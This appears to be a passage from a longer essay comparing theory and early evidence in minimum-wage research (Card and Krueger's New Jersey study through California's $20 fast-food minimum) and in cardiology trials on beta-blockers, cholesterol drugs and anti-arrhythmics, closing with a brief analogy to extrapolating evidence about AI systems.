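On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 an hour to $5.05, the highest of any state. Legislators had scheduled the increase two years earlier, when the state's economy was healthy. By 1992 New Jersey was in a recession, and they tried to soften the increase but narrowly failed. Because of the recession, a boom was unlikely to hide any job losses.

Card and Krueger surveyed 331 Burger King, KFC, Wendy's and Roy Rogers restaurants in New Jersey and 79 in neighbouring eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage stayed at $4.25. They surveyed them shortly before New Jersey's minimum wage rose and again in November and December. When 39 restaurants did not respond to the second round of calls, an interviewer drove to each one to check whether it had closed. Six had closed permanently, and Card and Krueger counted their employment as zero.

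The table gives average employment per restaurant, with each part-time worker counted as half a full-time one.

| | Pennsylvania | New Jersey | New Jersey minus Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 23.33 | 20.44 | −2.89 |
| After the rise | 21.17 | 21.03 | −0.14 |
| Change | −2.16 | +0.59 | +2.76 |

A simple before-and-after comparison in New Jersey would mix the effect of the minimum wage with the effects of the recession and the season. Card and Krueger therefore subtracted the change in Pennsylvania from the change in New Jersey, a method called difference-in-differences:

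$$(21.03 - 20.44) - (21.17 - 23.33) = 0.59 + 2.16 = 2.75$$

(The table shows 2.76 because the researchers subtracted before rounding.) Employment in New Jersey rose by about 13% relative to Pennsylvania, although the competitive model predicted a fall.

Most of this gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on assuming that New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have cut staff too. Card and Krueger tested this with the New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more, which the new law barely affected. These restaurants lost 2.04 workers on average, almost as many as Pennsylvania's, while those that had paid $4.25 gained 1.32, so something peculiar to Pennsylvania is unlikely to explain the result.

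The estimate was still imprecise, with a standard error of 1.36 and a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 5.4 extra workers. Card and Krueger calculated from the older studies that the competitive model implied a loss of 0.4 to 1.0 workers per restaurant. Assuming normally distributed errors, an estimate of +2.76 was about 0.3 times as probable if the true effect was a loss of 0.7 as it was if there was no effect. An economist who was 90% sure of that loss, and thought the only alternative was no effect, should have been left about 73% sure.

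So the survey alone was a good reason to doubt the prediction but not to abandon it. Card and Krueger also cited four other recent studies that had found no job losses. Together these should have changed beliefs further, though Card or Krueger had worked on three of the four, so the studies may have shared some flaws.

### The payroll records

The survey's critics could appeal to the general principle that people usually buy less of something when its price rises. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, contrasts the survey with a later study that found a fall in employment, and adds that a fall is "precisely what standard economic theory predicts should occur".

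Economists can reasonably ask for stronger evidence when a result contradicts a well-supported theory. But if they trust the later study because it agrees with the theory, they can't also count it as independent support for the theory.

The better objection was that the survey data might be wrong. Richard Berman, a lobbyist for restaurant companies, attacked the study in the Wall Street Journal, calling its data "grossly inaccurate" and citing payroll records from 71 restaurants, according to The American Prospect (2001). The economists David Neumark and William Wascher extended these records, and their sample eventually covered 235 restaurants, according to CEPR's *Krueger and the Minimum Wage*.

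*The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, an early version of the comment Neumark and Wascher published in 2000, repeated the difference-in-differences calculation for comparable sets of restaurants. New Jersey's employment relative to Pennsylvania's rose 17.6% in the survey data but fell by a statistically significant 4.6% in the payroll records.

Payroll records should be more accurate than a manager's answers over the phone. Card and Krueger accidentally interviewed 11 restaurants twice in the first round, and from the differences they estimated that about 30% of the variation in reported employment was error. But the standard error already allows for the imprecision that random mistakes add. These mistakes would not make New Jersey look better than Pennsylvania unless managers in the two states made different ones.

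The payroll sample had its own problems. Card and Krueger's reply, *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (1998), compared it with official employment data. They traced the disagreement to a few restaurants belonging to one franchisee, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania records for Berman's institute. The results also depended heavily on whether a firm reported its payroll weekly, every two weeks or monthly. After they adjusted for the reporting interval, the payroll sample showed no difference in the growth of working hours between the two states.

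The reply makes the 4.6% fall look unreliable, but it doesn't re-establish the 13% gain. The survey's finding that employment rose was probably wrong or at least exaggerated. Its more modest finding, that New Jersey did not lose many fast-food jobs, held up against the best challenge anyone had made to it.

### 138 more wage rises

In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Cengiz, Dube and colleagues studied 138 state-level minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016. They counted how many jobs paying less than the new minimum disappeared and how many extra jobs appeared at or slightly above it. If 100 jobs at $9 disappear after a state sets a $10 minimum and 100 extra jobs appear at $10 or $11, employers have raised pay without cutting jobs. If only 80 appear, 20 jobs have been lost.

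"The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs" examined 138 state-level minimum wage increases and found that the total number of low-wage jobs was essentially unchanged over the following five years. This is much stronger evidence than the New Jersey survey, because unusual local conditions in one state have little effect on an average over 138 cases. It also covers workers outside fast food.

The minimum wages in the study ranged from 37% to 59% of the median wage, according to UMass Amherst, where two of the researchers worked. The researchers found no sign of job losses even near the top of that range, but the study can't rule out losses above it.

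### Employers that set wages

Economists can explain these results by dropping the assumption that an employer can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage. Workers may not know about other jobs, or may live too far from them. A restaurant that wants more staff then has to offer higher pay, and usually has to give the same raise to the people it already employs. Economists call this wage-setting power, or monopsony.

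Suppose the restaurant from the earlier example can attract 20 workers at $10 an hour and must raise the hourly wage by 50 cents to attract each additional one. The 21st worker would accept $10.50 an hour and bring in $19. But the restaurant would also have to pay the other 20 an extra 50 cents each, so hiring that worker would cost $20.50 an hour. It therefore stops at 20 workers.

With a minimum wage of $12, the restaurant has to pay everyone $12 anyway, and 24 people are willing to work at that wage. Even the 24th brings in $16, so the restaurant hires them all. At higher minimum wages, plenty of people want the job, and the restaurant hires only those who bring in enough to cover their pay.

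| Minimum wage | Workers, if the restaurant can hire anyone at $10 | Workers, if it must raise pay to attract more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 |
| $12 | 28 | 24 |
| $16 | 24 | 24 |
| $20 | 20 | 20 |
| $24 | 16 | 16 |

The competitive model and the model in which employers have wage-setting power disagree about moderate minimum wages but make the same predictions from $16 upwards. Evidence that a moderate increase caused no job losses therefore supports the wage-setting model, but it doesn't imply that a much larger increase would also be harmless.

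Wage-setting power does not explain everything Card and Krueger found. A restaurant that hires more people should serve more meals and charge less for them, but after-tax meal prices rose about 3% faster in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, which fits the competitive model better. Card and Krueger suggested that restaurants might have changed the quality of their service, which would weaken the link between staff and prices. They also expected restaurants with wage-setting power to be short of staff, so they looked at those that had offered employees a bonus for finding recruits, but employment had not grown any faster there.

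*Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2024) found that pay at fast-food restaurants grew substantially without job losses during a seven-year rise in minimum wages to $15. In a CalMatters article (2024), published the month California introduced a much higher minimum wage for fast food, researchers involved in this work wrote that hundreds of studies had repeatedly found higher pay "without leading to even minor job losses". That overstates the agreement, since Neumark and Wascher's study did find losses.

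### California's $20 minimum

On April 1, 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. The new minimum was about 77% of the state's median wage, well above the range that Cengiz and colleagues had studied. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economist Jeffrey Clemens and his co-authors call the raise one of the largest one-time increases in American history.

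*Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025) estimated a loss of 18,000 jobs, or about 3%. A revised version, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, uses two government datasets. After one year, employment was 3% lower than expected in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages and 1.5% lower in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. After two years, it was about 3.5% lower in both. Under the old rule of thumb from studies of teenagers, a 25% increase in the minimum wage would reduce employment by 2.5% to 7.5%, so these estimates are about what a believer in the competitive model would have expected.

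*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) used the same two datasets and found little or no job loss. Arindrajit Dube, who also worked on the study of 138 increases, first made an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison using the Quarterly Census, which showed a 1.4% fall in employment, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper. He then compared California with a weighted mix of states, mostly Idaho and Utah, where fast-food employment had previously followed a similar path. The fall shrank to 0.3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

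Dube also found that far fewer workers left their jobs. Wage-setting power predicts this, since better pay makes people less likely to quit. But the finding only moderately favors wage-setting power over the competitive model, because workers might also hold on to their jobs if $20 jobs had become harder to find.

The drop in departures may also have distorted the Quarterly Census, which counts everyone on the payroll during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. If one worker quits and another takes over within that period, the census counts two people for one job. When fewer people quit, the count falls even if the number of jobs stays the same. Dube thinks this partly explains why the census showed larger losses than the Workforce Indicators. This explanation fits the two-year estimates less well, because Clemens and colleagues found the same loss in both datasets by then.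 Dube's Workforce Indicators data ended nine months after the increase.

Private data have not settled the matter either. Fortune (2026) reports on a study by Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, who had also worked on the rise to $15. The study used job postings, payroll data and mobile-phone locations, and found that weekly pay rose by 11% without any fall in employment. *Simply Can't Wait* (Pandit, 2025) estimated staffing by counting phones that stayed at a restaurant for more than four hours, and found a fall of 8%. Because the two studies used similar data but reached such different results, neither deserves much weight until someone explains the disagreement.

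Reich found that fast food prices rose about 1.5%. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that restaurant food prices in general rose 3.3% to 3.6%. The researchers think this partly reflects higher prices at restaurants the law did not cover. Customers paid at least some of the cost, as they did in New Jersey and as the competitive model predicts.

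The dispute was still going on in late 2026. Neumark, who had challenged the New Jersey survey, co-wrote a new study of individual restaurants, *We've Got You Covered* (Melo, Neumark and colleagues, 2026). *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) followed a month later. The synthetic controls in its title are weighted mixes of the kind Dube used.

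Whether California's increase is outside the range of the earlier evidence depends partly on how one measures it. Its effect on pay was not extreme. California's fast-food pay rose by only 7% or 8% in most of these estimates, because many workers already earned more than $16, while starting pay in New Jersey's restaurants rose by 10% in 1992. But in both models, the risk to jobs depends on how high the minimum wage is compared with what workers bring in. The ratio of the minimum wage to the median wage is probably a better guide to this risk, and none of the earlier studies covered a comparable ratio. Card and Krueger's New Jersey survey, however accurate, could not have shown whether a minimum wage at 77% of the median would reduce employment.

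## Heart medicine, where mechanism and trials conflicted three times

Economists studying the minimum wage argue about which places to compare because they can't assign wages to states at random. In medicine, a large randomized trial can settle a question that theory and small studies left open. Between 1989 and 1999, trials settled three such questions about heart disease. Doctors had reasoned from physiology that one group of drugs would harm patients with heart failure, but they were wrong. Their reasoning that lowering cholesterol would prevent deaths proved correct after years of discouraging results. The case for suppressing irregular heartbeats had looked stronger than either because early data seemed to confirm it, but a trial showed that the drugs used to do this killed patients.

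### Beta-blockers and the failing heart

Adrenaline and related hormones, called catecholamines, make the heart beat faster and harder by acting on beta receptors. Beta-blockers occupy those receptors and keep the hormones out, so the heart works less hard and needs less oxygen. The pharmacologist James Black developed the first ones around 1960 to treat angina, the chest pain people feel when narrowed arteries can't bring the heart enough oxygen.

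In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs, and the body compensates by releasing more catecholamines. Beta-blockers block the effects of these hormones, so giving them to these patients seemed likely to remove the support they depended on. *Evolution of β-blockers* (Baker, Hill and Summers, 2011) quotes a 1978 warning that such patients are "critically dependent on sympathetic activity", meaning the nerve signals that release these hormones. Early experiments on calves with heart failure added to the worry, according to a textbook chapter, *b-Adrenoreceptor antagonists and heart failure* (2011). *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure* (Lorenz and Ravens, 2025) says that a medical student in the 1960s would have failed the pharmacology exam for suggesting the treatment.

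Finn Waagstein, a young cardiologist in Gothenburg, had helped with experiments in which researchers tied off an artery in isolated rat hearts and measured a massive release of catecholamines. He suspected that the same thing happened in people during a heart attack and that the excess did harm. One night he injected a beta-blocker into a dying patient with a racing heart and severe chest pain. The pain subsided, and the patient's mild heart failure did not get worse. Waagstein's seniors accused him of risking patients' lives and eventually moved him to another ward. Before he left, he also treated a patient with severe heart failure and a pulse of 120. After repeated small doses, the pulse fell to 70 and the fluid in the patient's lungs began to clear within minutes.

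In 1975, Waagstein and his colleagues reported on seven patients with advanced heart failure and a fast resting pulse. The patients took a beta-blocker alongside their usual drugs for an average of 5.4 months, and all seven improved. Other cardiologists called the researchers irresponsible and "insane".

A report on seven selected patients with no control group is weak evidence by most standards. But the prevailing theory predicted that these patients would get worse, probably soon. If each had an even chance of deteriorating, the chance that none would was $(1/2)^7$, or 1 in 128. (The even chance is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the researchers did not leave out patients who did badly.) So the report was fairly good evidence that careful treatment was not disastrous for patients like these, but it gave almost no evidence about whether beta-blockers would help them live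 longer.

Sceptics replied that some patients with this disease recover on their own. Waagstein's group answered with a small 1989 study in which patients improved on a beta-blocker, got worse when they stopped taking it, and improved again when they restarted. Spontaneous recovery would be unlikely to match the timing of treatment so closely. The group had also reported that 52% of treated patients were alive after three years, compared with 10% of similar untreated patients. Later randomised trials found only about a third fewer deaths, so that comparison had greatly overstated the benefit, probably because the untreated patients were sicker to begin with.

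Waagstein had trouble funding a large trial because drug companies, which sold beta-blockers for high blood pressure, worried about the drugs' reputation. The first randomised trials were also hard to interpret. The American College of Cardiology's *Metoprolol CR/XL Randomized Intervention Trial in Congestive Heart Failure* (2010) summarises two of them. One found a reduction in deaths and heart transplants combined, while the other, CIBIS I, found no significant effect overall. In 1996, a group of American trials of the drug carvedilol reported 65% fewer deaths, but only 53 people had died. Two much larger trials settled the matter: *The Cardiac Insufficiency Bisoprolol Study II (CIBIS-II)* (1999) and MERIT-HF, reported in *Effect of metoprolol CR/XL in chronic heart failure* (1999).

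| Trial | Drug | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carvedilol trials | Carvedilol | 22 of 696 (3.2%) | 31 of 398 (7.8%) |
| CIBIS-II | Bisoprolol | 156 of 1,327 (11.8%) | 228 of 1,320 (17.3%) |
| MERIT-HF | Metoprolol | 145 of 1,990 (7.3%) | 217 of 2,001 (10.8%) |

CIBIS-II and MERIT-HF both stopped early because the benefit was clear, and each found that the drug it tested reduced the risk of death by 34%. Across the two trials, doctors prevented one death for about every 23 patients they treated for a little over a year.

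The older theory had left out what catecholamines do in the long term. They help a failing heart at first, but Baker and colleagues explain that continued exposure kills heart muscle cells, causes scarring and changes the heart's shape. Beta-blockers reduce this damage. Drugs that stimulate the beta receptors provided a test of the same idea in reverse. *Catecholamines, cardiac β-adrenergic receptors, and heart failure* (2000) reports that these drugs improved the pumping of failing hearts but shortened patients' lives. Xamoterol, which blocks the receptors but also partly stimulates them, had a similar result in severe heart failure. Within 13 weeks, 9.2% of patients taking it had died, compared with 3.7% on placebo.

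The old theory was right about the first hours and days of treatment, when beta-blockers weaken the heartbeat. Waagstein always insisted on raising the dose slowly. Patients in CIBIS-II started on an eighth of the maximum dose, and those in MERIT-HF took eight weeks to reach the full dose. A short trial at full strength might well have seemed to confirm that the treatment was dangerous. In *Treatment of chronic heart failure with β-adrenergic receptor antagonists*, Bristow (2011) estimates that the evidence for beta-blockers took 20 years to become undeniable.

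### Cholesterol and the drugs that barely lowered it

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol through the blood. Some lodge in artery walls, where fatty deposits build up over decades. If a deposit in one of the heart's arteries breaks open, a clot can form on it and block the artery, which causes a heart attack.

By the 1970s there was good evidence for much of this. People with high cholesterol had more heart attacks, although their diet or habits might also have been different. Stronger evidence came from a rare inherited disease, familial hypercholesterolaemia. Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein found that people with the disease have a faulty gene for the receptor that removes LDL from the blood. Children who inherit it from both parents have extremely high LDL and can have heart attacks before they grow up. They differ from other children mainly in one gene, so LDL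 itself is the most likely cause.

Preventing deaths by lowering cholesterol proved much harder. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of men who had already had a heart attack, researchers stopped giving two cholesterol-lowering treatments, oestrogen and a form of thyroid hormone, because they seemed to be doing harm. In a World Health Organization trial that reported in 1978, researchers in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague gave about 10,000 healthy men with high cholesterol either the drug clofibrate or capsules of olive oil for about five years. Clofibrate lowered cholesterol by about 9%. The men who took it had about 25% fewer non-fatal heart attacks but no fewer fatal ones, and significantly more of them died from any cause.

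Critics had some reason to conclude that the theory was wrong, or that lowering cholesterol prevented heart attacks but was dangerous in other ways. In 1990, Matthew Muldoon and colleagues pooled trials covering about 25,000 people, most of them men without heart disease. Treated people were less likely to die from heart disease but no less likely to die overall, partly because more of them died from accidents, suicide or violence.

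Most of these trials could not have detected the benefit that the theory implied. In a trial that American researchers published in 1984, 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either a placebo or cholestyramine, a powder that binds bile acids in the gut and so makes the liver use up cholesterol. It lowered LDL by about 0.7 millimoles per litre more than the placebo did. From later trials of better drugs, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration estimated in 2010 that each reduction of 1 millimole per litre lowers the overall risk of death by about 10%. In the placebo group 71 men died, so the expected number in the treated group was about

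$$71 \times 0.9^{0.7} \approx 66$$

The actual number was 68. Chance alone makes two counts of this size differ by about 12, so the trial was very unlikely to detect a difference of five. A result of "no fewer deaths" was nearly as probable if the theory was true as if it was false. Koch's tube of carbon dioxide had the same problem. The trial did find 19% fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths combined, which were common enough for a difference to be detectable.

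The extra deaths on clofibrate needed a different explanation. The drug makes the body excrete more cholesterol into bile and so causes gallstones, and the extra deaths came from a mixture of causes other than heart disease. The men's death rate was 47% higher than the comparison group's while they were taking clofibrate, but only 5% higher afterwards. This fits a toxic drug, but it could also fit the idea that low cholesterol is itself harmful, since the men's cholesterol presumably rose again when they stopped. If low cholesterol is harmful, a drug that lowers it much further by another route should do more damage than clofibrate, but if clofibrate was simply toxic, such a drug should save lives.

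Statins made that test possible. They block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol, and the liver responds by taking more LDL out of the blood. The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (4S), published in 1994, gave a statin or a placebo to 4,444 people with heart disease and raised cholesterol and followed them for about five years. The statin lowered LDL by 35% and reduced deaths by 30%, from 256 of 2,223 people on the placebo to 182 of 2,221 on the statin. Deaths from causes other than heart and artery disease were almost equal, at 49 on the placebo and 46 on the statin, so there was no sign of the harm critics had feared.

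4S did not prove that lower LDL was the reason, because statins have other effects, such as reducing inflammation. Stronger evidence has come from people whose genes give them lower LDL and from drugs that lower it in other ways. In 2006, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues found that Black Americans with a particular kind of mutation in the PCSK9 gene had 28% lower LDL and 88% less coronary heart disease. Drugs that imitate this mutation also prevent heart attacks, as does a drug that stops the gut from absorbing cholesterol. These drugs have little in common with statins except that they lower LDL.

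### The failure of "good" cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry some cholesterol from the tissues back to the liver. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, so it became known as good cholesterol. Raising HDL seemed a natural next step after statins.

Pfizer's drug torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. The company tested it on 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, all of whom also took a statin. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by a further 25%, so it looked excellent on both measures. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because too many patients taking the drug were dying. The final count was 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without it.

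Supporters of the HDL theory blamed the drug, which was reasonable because torcetrapib raised blood pressure and other drugs of the same type might not. Supporters of the LDL theory had said much the same about clofibrate and been right. But in 2012 a trial of dalcetrapib, which raised HDL by about 30% with little effect on LDL or blood pressure, found no benefit. Anacetrapib doubled HDL and reduced coronary events by 9%, but it also lowered LDL by enough to explain the benefit.

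People could have seen from genetic evidence that the two theories were not equally strong. Doctors knew long before 4S that inherited high LDL causes early heart attacks. The genetic evidence for HDL was poor. A 1996 study of Japanese-American men found that those with a mutation in the gene for torcetrapib's target had higher HDL but, if anything, more heart disease. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant of a different gene that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. Based on the usual link between HDL and heart attacks, they expected carriers to have a 13% lower risk, but their risk was the same as everyone else's. HDL seems to be mostly a sign of good health rather than a cause of it.

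### Irregular beats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start early in the heart's main pumping chambers. CDEK's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)* explains that cardiologists took these beats seriously because survivors with frequent or complex ones were more likely to die suddenly. The severity of the damage to their hearts did not appear to account for this. Sudden death usually happens when the heart's rhythm becomes too fast or chaotic to pump blood, and a badly timed premature beat can start such a rhythm. Suppressing the premature beats should therefore have saved lives.

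The drugs encainide and flecainide were very good at suppressing them. In the 1980s the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a pilot study with 500 patients, which showed that doctors could find suitable patients, adjust the doses and keep people on the drugs for a year. The study was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both drugs for dangerous or troublesome rhythms, and their manufacturers promoted them vigorously. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

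There were warnings, though none was conclusive. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* notes that earlier trials of such drugs, apart from beta-blockers, had found no significant benefit, and several had not even found a trend towards one. The institute's planners thought this might be because the trials were small, chose the wrong patients or used the wrong doses. But Chalmers (2015) says that reviews of these trials in the late 1980s had already shown that the drugs were likely to be lethal. In a 1980 British trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The researchers thought this was probably chance and did not publish the result until 1993.

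The full-scale trial, CAST, began in 1987 with a design that favored the drugs. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, and only the 75% whose premature beats went away entered the comparison. Researchers then randomly assigned these patients to continue treatment or take a placebo. By the usual measure, the treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The monitoring board had not expected anything like this, and the institute stopped that part of the trial. The full report in 1991 included some later data, and NEJM Journal Watch gives the updated totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine,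 until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths.

Nobody knows how many people the drugs had killed outside the trial. Many of the 200,000 people taking them had been prescribed them for other rhythm problems. If a quarter of the 200,000 had resembled the patients in CAST, the difference in death rates in the preliminary report would imply about 2,300 extra deaths in ten months.

The 1991 report could not explain the deaths. The most widely accepted explanation since then is that the drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slow signal can circle back and set off the same muscle again, which starts the kind of rhythm the drugs were supposed to prevent. Doctors already knew that these drugs sometimes made rhythms worse, but they had assumed that the benefit of fewer premature beats would outweigh the harm.

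### Why surrogate measures mislead

Premature beats were a surrogate measure, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. Researchers use surrogates because waiting for deaths takes years and thousands of patients, whereas a portable heart monitor can show within days whether premature beats have stopped. The danger is easier to see if we split a drug's effect on deaths into two parts:

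$$\Delta D = b\,\Delta S + d$$

Here $\Delta D$ is the change in deaths, $\Delta S$ is the change in the surrogate, $b$ is how much a change in the surrogate affects deaths, and $d$ is the effect on deaths of everything else the drug does. A short trial measures only $\Delta S$. To predict $\Delta D$ from $\Delta S$, researchers have to assume they know $b$ and that $d$ is small.

They usually estimate $b$ from people who are not taking the drug, by checking whether those with a worse surrogate die more often. This works only if the surrogate causes the deaths. If damage to the heart causes both premature beats and sudden death, stopping the beats removes a sign of the damage without repairing it. In the studies before CAST, researchers had tried to adjust for heart damage, but they could do so only for the kinds they could measure. The side effects in $d$ are even harder to predict, because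 they can't be observed in people who have never taken the drug.

| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Probable reason for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | Cholesterol down 9% | $b$ was real, but the change was small and $d$ was harmful |
| Simvastatin | LDL down 35% | $b$ was real, the change was large and $d$ was small |
| Torcetrapib | HDL up 72% | $b$ was close to zero and $d$ was harmful |
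| Encainide and flecainide | Premature beats mostly gone | $d$ was harmful, and $b$ is uncertain |

CAST can't determine $b$ for premature beats, because suppressing them might have saved a few lives while the drugs' other effects killed many more people. A European trial of amiodarone, which works differently, provided a hint in 1997. The drug reduced deaths from irregular rhythms by about a third in heart attack survivors, but total deaths were 103 on the drug and 102 on placebo. Beta-blockers do save lives after a heart attack, as Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993) concluded from an overview of many trials, but Maloney thought this had little to do with premature beats.

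The pumping strength of a failing heart was also a misleading surrogate for survival. Drugs that stimulate the heart increased pumping strength but shortened patients' lives, while beta-blockers, which reduced it at first, helped patients live longer. Doctors measured the immediate change correctly in both cases.

Surrogates are still useful because medicine would be much slower without them. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, who reviewed a series of such failures in 1996, recommended using surrogates mainly in early trials, to decide which treatments deserve a large trial. LDL has since earned more trust than that because treatments with very different side effects have all reduced heart attacks when they reduced LDL. It would be a strange coincidence if $d$ were beneficial in every case. Even so, more people died when taking torcetrapib, which lowered LDL by 25%.

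### How much a mechanism should count

Failures like CAST helped the movement for evidence-based medicine, which set out its programme in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1992. The movement's founders wrote that reasoning from physiology was not a sufficient basis for treating patients, and that doctors should look first for well-designed studies of what happened to people who had the treatment. A ranking that the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine published in 2011 makes this explicit for questions about whether a treatment helps:

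1. systematic reviews of randomised trials
2. single randomised trials, or other studies with a dramatic effect
3. controlled studies without random assignment
4. case series and similar studies
5. reasoning from mechanisms

By this ranking, Waagstein's seven patients outrank all the physiology against them, which looks right in hindsight. But the ranking would not have prevented the mistake that led to CAST. The pilot study was randomised and double-blind, and its results were accurate. Its weakness was that it measured premature beats rather than deaths, and a ranking of study designs does not address that. (GRADE, another widely used system, does lower its rating of evidence when the outcome is a surrogate.)

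The philosopher Jeremy Howick led the group that wrote the Oxford ranking, but he doesn't think doctors should ignore mechanisms. With Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson, he argued in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010) that an argument from a mechanism is a chain of inferences from the treatment to something patients care about. Most such arguments fail because a link is missing or because the body responds in a way nobody allowed for. They think such an argument should count as evidence alongside comparative studies when the chain has no important gaps and accounts for how complicated and uncertain the body's responses are.

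The case for beta-blockers being harmful fails this test because nobody had followed the chain beyond the first few days. The case for encainide fails it because the chain included only the drug's effect on premature beats. The cholesterol theory does better. By 1978, researchers had separate evidence that a faulty receptor raises LDL and that very high LDL leads to early heart attacks. They lacked evidence for the last link, that lowering LDL in middle age would still help. But people who have seen a trial's outcome can always find the gap in the losing argument, and Howick's test would be more convincing if people had a record of using it to find gaps beforehand.

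Federica Russo and Jon Williamson would give mechanisms a larger role. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), they argue that researchers normally need evidence both that the supposed effect is more common when the cause is present and that some mechanism connects them before they can establish that one causes the other. In later work with Brendan Clarke and others, they argue that evidence of mechanisms should be considered alongside trials rather than ranked below them.

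A deliberately absurd trial supports their point. In 2001, Leonard Leibovici published a randomised study of 3,393 hospital patients with bloodstream infections. He had someone pray for half of them several years after they had left hospital. Those patients had had shorter fevers and shorter stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer works backwards in time. A strict reading of the ranking gives no reason to reject the result, but anyone who considers mechanisms can dismiss it at once. Bayes' rule also supports dismissing it, because a modest likelihood ratio barely raises a probability that starts near zero.

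CAST is a difficult case for Russo and Williamson's thesis. Because of the deaths in the trial, doctors stopped prescribing encainide to similar patients, and they were right to do so before anyone could explain the deaths. Similarly, people took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Defenders of the thesis can reply that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of the details. Cardiologists did already know that drugs like encainide could disturb the heart's rhythm. But if that is enough, the requirement will rarely rule anything out, apart from cases like Leibovici's.

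Mechanisms are probably most useful for deciding whether a trial's result applies to other patients. The CIBIS-II researchers warned against extending their result to people with the most severe and unstable heart failure, who, according to the old theory, depend most on catecholamines. The newer theory suggested that these patients might gain the most, because they have the most damage to prevent. A later trial of carvedilol in 2,289 people with severe heart failure found 35% fewer deaths. But Lorenz and Ravens report that beta-blockers seem to do little for patients who have similar symptoms but whose hearts still pump out a normal share of their blood with each beat. A trial of another beta-blocker, bucindolol, in 2,708 patients found only 10% fewer deaths, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

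The philosopher Daniel Steel calls one difficulty with using mechanisms this way the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a result to a new group, we need to know that the mechanism works similarly there. But if we have to study the new group thoroughly to find that out, we no longer need the original result. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the mechanism where the groups are most likely to differ. For severe heart failure, that would mean checking whether blocking catecholamines still does more good than harm when the heart has almost no strength in reserve. Physiologists could give reasons for either answer, and it took another trial to settle the question.

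## What separated the winners, and where AI evidence falls

Steel's circle is a problem for AI too, because nobody can study a system far more capable than today's to check whether results about present models apply to it. Scientists in 1900, 1970 and 1985 similarly had to choose between a theory and early data before anyone knew which was right. The table compares the information they had.

| Case | What the theory rested on | What the early data measured | Who was right | Why the other side lost |
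|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 1900 | Radiation physics and moonlight that had crossed the whole atmosphere | Absorption in a 30 cm tube | Theory | The tube had no thin upper air, and both sides should have expected almost the same reading |
| Satellites, 1990s | The same physics, with computer models | Air temperature, indirectly | Theory, on the direction | Errors in the record were about as large as the predicted warming |
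| Ozone, 1985 | Laboratory rates for reactions between gases | Total ozone over one station | Data, on size and place | The models left out reactions on cloud particles |
| Inflation, 1970 | Reasoning about what workers and firms expect | The link between past and present inflation | Theory | The estimates mixed up expectations with how long inflation used to last |
| Minimum wage, 1992 | Competition between employers | Jobs at 410 restaurants | Data, for moderate minimums | The theory assumed that employers have no power over wages |
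| Beta-blockers, 1975 | What stress hormones do for the heart in the short term | Improvement in seven patients | Data | The theory left out the damage those hormones do over months |
| Cholesterol, 1978–1990 | Inherited disease and the biology of LDL | Deaths in trials of weak drugs | Theory | The trials could not detect the expected benefit, and one drug was toxic |
| Premature heartbeats, 1980s | The link between extra beats and sudden death | Extra beats, but not deaths | Neither | The drugs stopped the beats and caused deadly rhythms of their own |

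Theory won four times, data won three times, and once a theory and the early data that seemed to confirm it were both misleading. The reasons in the last column are more useful than the tally, because an observer could have noticed some of them at the time. They suggest six questions:

1. Did the data measure the quantity the theory is about?
2. Did the data come from the regime the prediction is about?
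3. Would the rival theory have predicted the same data?
4. Has anyone confirmed the parts of the theory independently?
5. Did the theory predict anything in advance?
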